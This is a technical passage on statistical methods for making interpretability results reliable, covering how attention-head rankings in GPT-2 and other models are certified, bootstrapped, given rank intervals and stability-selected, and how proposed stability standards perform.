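This test spares regulators from deciding which output measure or search method is right. They only need to check whether the list of options is reasonable. That could be difficult, because a provider can raise π\* by leaving out options or by making the claim vaguer, and a claim as vague as "the circuit is somewhere in the network" would always pass.

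A consistent claim can still be inaccurate. Random circuits with 1,000 or more edges all led to the same claim, so they would pass the test with a π\* of 100%. A useful version of the test would also require that the circuits work and that their claim differ from the one random circuits of the same size lead to.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure that keeps testing interventions until it can certify a claim about a circuit at a chosen error rate, such as the claim that at most two heads are enough to carry the answer. A set of heads passes if copying its activations from another prompt makes the model give that prompt's answer often enough. The number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the best set's success rate and the required rate, so a gap half as large requires about four times as many trials.

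Researchers tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in each of six GPT-2 models on indirect object identification (IOI). The original GPT-2 small needed three heads. The other five models, which were trained with a different recipe and differed from each other only in the seed, needed two. All six were at least 98.9% accurate, so their accuracy did not reveal this difference.

The count also depends on the success rate that the researcher requires. At 95%, some of the five retrained models needed two heads and others needed three. In one model, the count went from two to three and back during the second half of training. A provider could therefore certify with very little statistical error that two heads are enough, while another analyst with a slightly stricter threshold could certify that they are not.

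## How can a ranking be made and reported so that others can rely on it?

How much checking a ranking needs depends on its use. An engineer who wants to prune a model, or steer it by changing a few heads, needs one set of components that works on new prompts, even if another search would find a different set that works equally well. A researcher who claims that ten particular heads carry out a task also needs repeated searches to find the same heads. Anyone who claims that one head matters more than another needs evidence for that order, which a list of averages doesn't provide.

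### Scanning 144 heads, step by step

The procedure below covers all three uses for a screen of GPT-2 small's heads on indirect object identification (IOI).

1. Fix the measure, the contrast and the length of the list before scoring anything. Here, the measure is the logit difference, and the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a random third name. A head's score is the drop in the logit difference when its output comes from the corrupted run. The list holds ten heads.
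2. Generate 1,500 prompts from each of two templates, A and B. Put 500 from each aside until the last step.
3. Score every head on the other 1,000 prompts from template A. Keep the whole table of 1,000 rows and 144 columns, not just the averages.
4. Draw 1,000 rows from the table with replacement, average each column and rank the heads. Do this 1,000 times and record how often each head enters the top ten.
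5. Calculate a rank interval for each head from the same table, as described below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for template B. Then rank the heads on template A by a second method, such as restoring each head in the corrupted run.
7. On the held-out prompts, ablate the selected heads together. Compare the result with 99 random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer.

The numbers in this table are invented. They show five of the heads that such a screen might report.

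| Head | Average effect on A | Rank interval on A | Top-ten share, A | Top-ten share, B | Rank on A by restoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.40 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| Q | 0.90 | 2–3 | 100% | 100% | 41 |
| R | 0.88 | 2–3 | 100% | 4% | 5 |
| S | 0.300 | 10–11 | 65% | 71% | 12 |
| T | 0.295 | 10–11 | 35% | 48% | 9 |

Head P ranks near the top in every column. The model depends on Q, but restoring Q alone does little, so Q probably works only together with other heads. R is consistently on the list for template A but not for template B, and testing more prompts from template A would not have shown this. Either S or T could rank tenth, so the researcher should either name both or end the list at nine.

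Suppose ablating the listed heads lowers the logit difference on held-out prompts from 3.5 to 0.4, while ablating any of the 99 random sets leaves it at 2.9 or higher. The p-value is 1/100, and an engineer could stop testing at that point.

Exact patching accounts for most of the computation. Each prompt needs a clean run, a corrupted run and 144 patched runs, which makes 146,000 runs per template. Restoring adds 144,000 runs, and the final test on 1,000 held-out prompts adds about 100,000, for a total of roughly 540,000. Steps 4 and 5 reuse the stored table and need no model runs. Attribution patching would reduce each 146,000-run screen to 3,000 passes but would introduce approximation error.

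If the prompts come from many templates, step 4 should draw whole templates instead of single prompts, because prompts from the same template aren't independent.

Wang and colleagues did much of this in their study of heads that find answers in long videos. They tested their heads on held-out examples against matched random heads, and checked whether the ranking changed when the answer was spoken instead of shown on screen. In eight models, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 to 0.92, and 69 to 83% of the top 5% of heads were the same. Random sets of the same size would share fewer than three heads. The agreement also held when they left out any one of the three combinations of video and number used to find the heads, though three is a small sample.

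### Rank intervals

A rank interval gives the best and worst ranks that a component could plausibly have. *Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2023) constructs such intervals for the input features of a prediction model. In one of its examples, with samples of 50 observations from a bike-sharing dataset, one order of the features appeared in 69.4% of samples and another in 29.1%.

Their method needs only a table of scores, so it also works for heads. It compares every pair of heads with a paired t-test, which uses the difference between the two scores on each prompt and so allows for heads that rise and fall together. After a correction for multiple tests, such as Holm's, the interval for a head runs from

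best rank = 1 + (number of heads that score significantly higher)

to

worst rank = 144 − (number of heads that score significantly lower)

An interval can miss the true rank only if at least one of the significant comparisons is wrong. The correction keeps the chance of any such error at or below 5%, so all 144 intervals contain the true ranks at least 95% of the time. To rank heads by the size of their effect, a researcher can first reverse the signs of the effects for heads with clearly negative averages.

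A list of every head whose interval reaches rank 10 or better contains all the true top ten at least 95% of the time. In the invented example, this list has eleven members because it includes both S and T. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) uses the same property to derive sets of candidates for first place, second place and so on.

The shares from step 4 can't replace these intervals. Neuhof and Benjamini found that simple bootstrap intervals for ranks fail to cover the true ranks, consistent with the earlier warnings about journals and schools.

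The guarantee makes the intervals wide. With two one-sided tests for each of the 10,296 pairs, the strictest threshold is about 4.6 standard errors. The earlier pair of heads had means of 1.0 and 0.9 and standard deviations of half of each mean. If their scores are independent, an even chance of separating them requires about 950 prompts. If the correlation is 0.5, it requires about half as many.

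### Stability selection

*Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) gives a rule, with an error bound, for how high a selection frequency, such as a top-ten share, must be for a component to be kept. A researcher draws about 100 random halves of the data, runs the whole selection on each half, and keeps the components selected in at least a share π of the halves. The paper recommends a π between 0.6 and 0.9 and reports that results change little within this range.

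If there are p components and each half selects q of them on average, the expected number of false selections V satisfies

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) · p)

For top-ten lists from 144 heads, the bound is 100/(0.8 × 144), or 0.87, when π is 0.9, and 3.5 when π is 0.6. The bound grows with the square of the list's length, so for top-40 lists it is 13.9 even when π is 0.9.

The argument behind it has four steps:

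1. Split the prompts into two halves. They have no prompts in common, so a head with a 10/144 chance of making a top-ten list makes both lists with a probability of (10/144)², or about 0.5%.
2. A head that makes the list in 90% of all halves must make both lists in at least 80% of the splits, since each failure spoils only one split.
3. A head that makes both lists in 0.5% of splits on average can reach 80% with a probability of at most 0.5%/0.8, or about 0.6%.
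4. Over 144 heads, this adds up to at most 0.87 false selections.

The first step assumes that every head without an effect has the same chance of selection. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains in these practical terms a broader assumption that Meinshausen and Bühlmann make, called exchangeability. They concede that exchangeability is a stronger assumption than one would wish. They also assume that the selection is no worse than random guessing, which they consider harmless.

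Attention heads could easily violate it. Suppose 20 heads have no average effect but much noisier scores than the others, so that each has a 30% chance of making the list. The same calculation then gives a bound of up to 2.25 false selections from these 20 heads alone. Dividing each average by its standard error would make the chances more equal, but it would also change what the ranking measures, because a small, steady effect could then rank above a large, variable one.

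*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) removes the assumption by changing what the bound counts. The method draws the halves in complementary pairs and limits the number of selected components that have a low chance of selection, whether or not they have an effect. For the 144 heads, the bound is again 0.87, but it now applies to heads with at most a 10/144 chance of making the list, which excludes the 20 noisy heads. It guarantees that the list contains few heads that a new sample would rarely select, but not that the listed heads are important.

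Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested their method on the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium. They shuffled all but six genes across the samples, so that the shuffled genes carried no information about vitamin production. A standard regression method, tuned by cross-validation, selected 14 of the shuffled genes. When they used selection frequencies instead, at least four of the six real genes stood out clearly, and all six did when they also randomised the method's penalties.

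### Does resampling improve edge selection?

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and plots their faithfulness against their size. Its first measure, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under this curve, so it rewards circuits that do better than the full model. Its second, the circuit-model distance (CMD), is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so it penalises any departure from the full model.

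Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, bootstrapped edge scores from integrated gradients. Over ten samples, 9.1% of edges changed sign in GPT-2 on IOI and 6.5% in Qwen2.5-0.5B on multiple-choice questions. They then kept only the edges whose scores were consistently positive or consistently negative. The table compares this filter with the usual greedy search on validation data.

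| Model and task | CPR, usual | CPR, filtered | CMD, usual | CMD, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen2.5, IOI | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma 2, IOI | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Gemma 2, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Gemma 2, easy science questions | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

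Resampling improved CPR, which measures how well the circuit performs (higher is better), by 1 to 16% in all six cases. But it worsened CMD, which measures how much the circuit differs from the full model (lower is better), in four of the six. The filter may have removed many weak edges that the circuit needs to match the full model.

The gains were smaller on new data. For the public test, Nikankin and colleagues combined the filter with an optimiser that chooses all edges at once, and CPR rose in four of six cases. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports private test results for a submission that also guaranteed a minimum share of positive edges. The submission beat plain integrated gradients on CPR in seven of nine cases. On CMD, it was better in three cases, equal in three and worse in three. Its worst CMD result was 0.45, for Llama-3.1-8B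 on multiple choice, compared with 0.14 for integrated gradients and 0.74 for random selection.

The multiple-choice results are particularly uncertain because that task has only 110 training prompts and 50 for each test. When Nikankin and colleagues raised the number of resamples from 5 to 15, Qwen's CPR on this task fell from 1.39 to 1.08, below its score of 1.24 without the filter.

The filter is also weaker than it looks. It keeps an edge if the interval

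average ± 1.96 · (standard deviation of the bootstrap averages) / √(number of resamples)

lies entirely on one side of a threshold. The standard deviation of bootstrap averages already estimates the standard error of the score, so dividing it again makes the interval too narrow. With ten resamples it has about a third of the correct width, and with enough resamples nearly every edge would pass. If the threshold is zero, about 55% of edges with no average effect would pass with ten resamples, compared with the intended 5%. A correct interval might help more, or it might remove too many edges, and these results can't settle which.

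Both measures concern performance, so they don't show whether the filtered lists are more repeatable. The same is true of the results for averaging the scores of several methods. Arad and colleagues report that an average of three gradient-based scores gave a CPR of 2.11 for GPT-2 on IOI, compared with 1.85 for the best single score. For Qwen on multiple choice, the average gave 0.79 and the best single score 1.16. Averaging may be a good way to get one working circuit, but a researcher who makes claims about particular edges should also report where the methods disagree.

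Méloux and colleagues suggest that future searches penalise edges whose scores vary a lot across the dataset. The penalty could make lists more stable, but it would also exclude a head that matters in only a few templates.

### Proposed standards

Méloux and colleagues propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, and adding a warning about reliability if it falls short. They call the figure tentative and say that the field needs to discuss it. They also ask researchers to report how much the circuit error varies, justify their settings, and repeat the search with different strengths of corruption.

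This standard is demanding. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their own bootstrap experiments, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 meets it, and its circuits consist of a single edge.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, review the field and list stability as one of five things to evaluate, alongside faithful scores, completeness, causal validity and usefulness to people. They suggest three measures of stability:

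- Cross-seed agreement is the average similarity between the components found with different seeds.
- Hyperparameter sensitivity is the difference between the highest and lowest results over a range of settings, divided by the average result.
- Paraphrase consistency is 1 minus the variance of a component's effect across paraphrases, divided by its mean squared effect.

For a single prompt, paraphrase consistency equals 1/(1 + c²), where c is the coefficient of variation. Consistency is 0.8 when the standard deviation is half the mean, and 0.5 when the two are equal. It measures the effect of components that the researcher has already chosen, so it doesn't show whether a new search would choose them again.

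Hyperparameter sensitivity can also be low when circuit membership is unstable. For the small IOI circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in the instruct Llama model, the sensitivity of the circuit error is only 0.18, although most of these circuits overlap little with the reference circuit. Testing more settings can widen the gap between the highest and lowest results but can't shrink it, so a thorough test tends to look worse than a quick one.

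Barez and colleagues recommend reporting fragile findings as well as stable ones and comparing selected components with random sets of the same size. They also recommend measuring an effect's specificity by dividing the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on all tested behaviours. They acknowledge that thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and that a full evaluation may be too resource-intensive for large studies. A provider who files a claim with a regulator would also have to vary the analytic settings, as the preprint on GPT-2 small proposes.

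### Where a fixed threshold fails

Whether a ranking meets a threshold on the Jaccard index depends heavily on where the researcher cuts the list. For a list of ten heads, a threshold of 0.8 allows one replacement but not two, because two lower the index to 0.67. Suppose the top seven heads never change and the next six are tied for the last three places. The index then averages about 0.75, so the list fails, while a list of only the top seven heads from the same screen has an index of 1.

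Large sets have the opposite problem, because two random sets that each contain 89% of the components reach an overlap score of 0.8. A fairer measure would correct for the overlap expected by chance, as kappa does.

This correction doesn't help with redundant components. If two heads do the same job equally well and only one can be included, two resamples will often include different heads, however many prompts the researcher adds. The low index then reflects redundancy in the model, so a better estimate wouldn't raise it.

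A method can also make the same mistake in every resample. A program that ranks heads by their number gets an index of 1 because its ranking never changes, and saturated gradients or faulty ablation code can produce equally consistent errors. Only a second method and a test on the model's behaviour can expose such errors, so the 0.8 threshold is better used as a reason to examine a result more closely than as a pass mark.

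### Cores, distributions and groups

A researcher who has kept the table of scores can report a core and a periphery without extra runs. The core could contain heads selected in at least 90% of resamples, and the periphery those selected in 10 to 90%. In the invented screen, S and T would be in the periphery for template A. Requiring a component to appear every time would be too strict, because the core would then shrink as the researcher adds resamples. Such a core might also be unable to do the task, as the strict core was in the word-frequency experiments, so any core needs its own test on held-out prompts.

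Reporting each component's frequency separately doesn't show whether two components enter the list together or replace each other. Méloux and colleagues suggest reporting a probability distribution over circuits, with the bootstrapped circuits as a first approximation. Testing 100 of these circuits on 500 prompts takes 50,000 runs. Resampling needs no extra runs for one-at-a-time scores, but a learned mask would need 100 separate training runs. This distribution shows only how one method responds to different prompts, not whether other working circuits exist.

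Ranking groups of components deals with redundancy more directly. Meinshausen and Bühlmann note that one can count how often a selection includes at least one member of a group, or all of them. In the invented screen, at least one of S and T enters the top ten for template A every time, although neither does so reliably alone. But S and T may have similar scores without doing the same job.

Ablating the two heads together can distinguish these cases. If the heads work independently, the joint effect should be about 0.595, the sum of their separate effects. If each can replace the other, the joint effect should be much larger, as in the model min(1, a + b).

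Testing one pair of heads on 1,000 prompts takes 1,000 runs, so testing all 190 pairs among the top 20 heads takes 190,000. This would still miss backup heads that score near zero when tested alone. Testing all 10,296 pairs would find many of them, but it takes about 10.3 million runs, roughly 70 times as many as the original screen. It could still miss a function shared by three heads.
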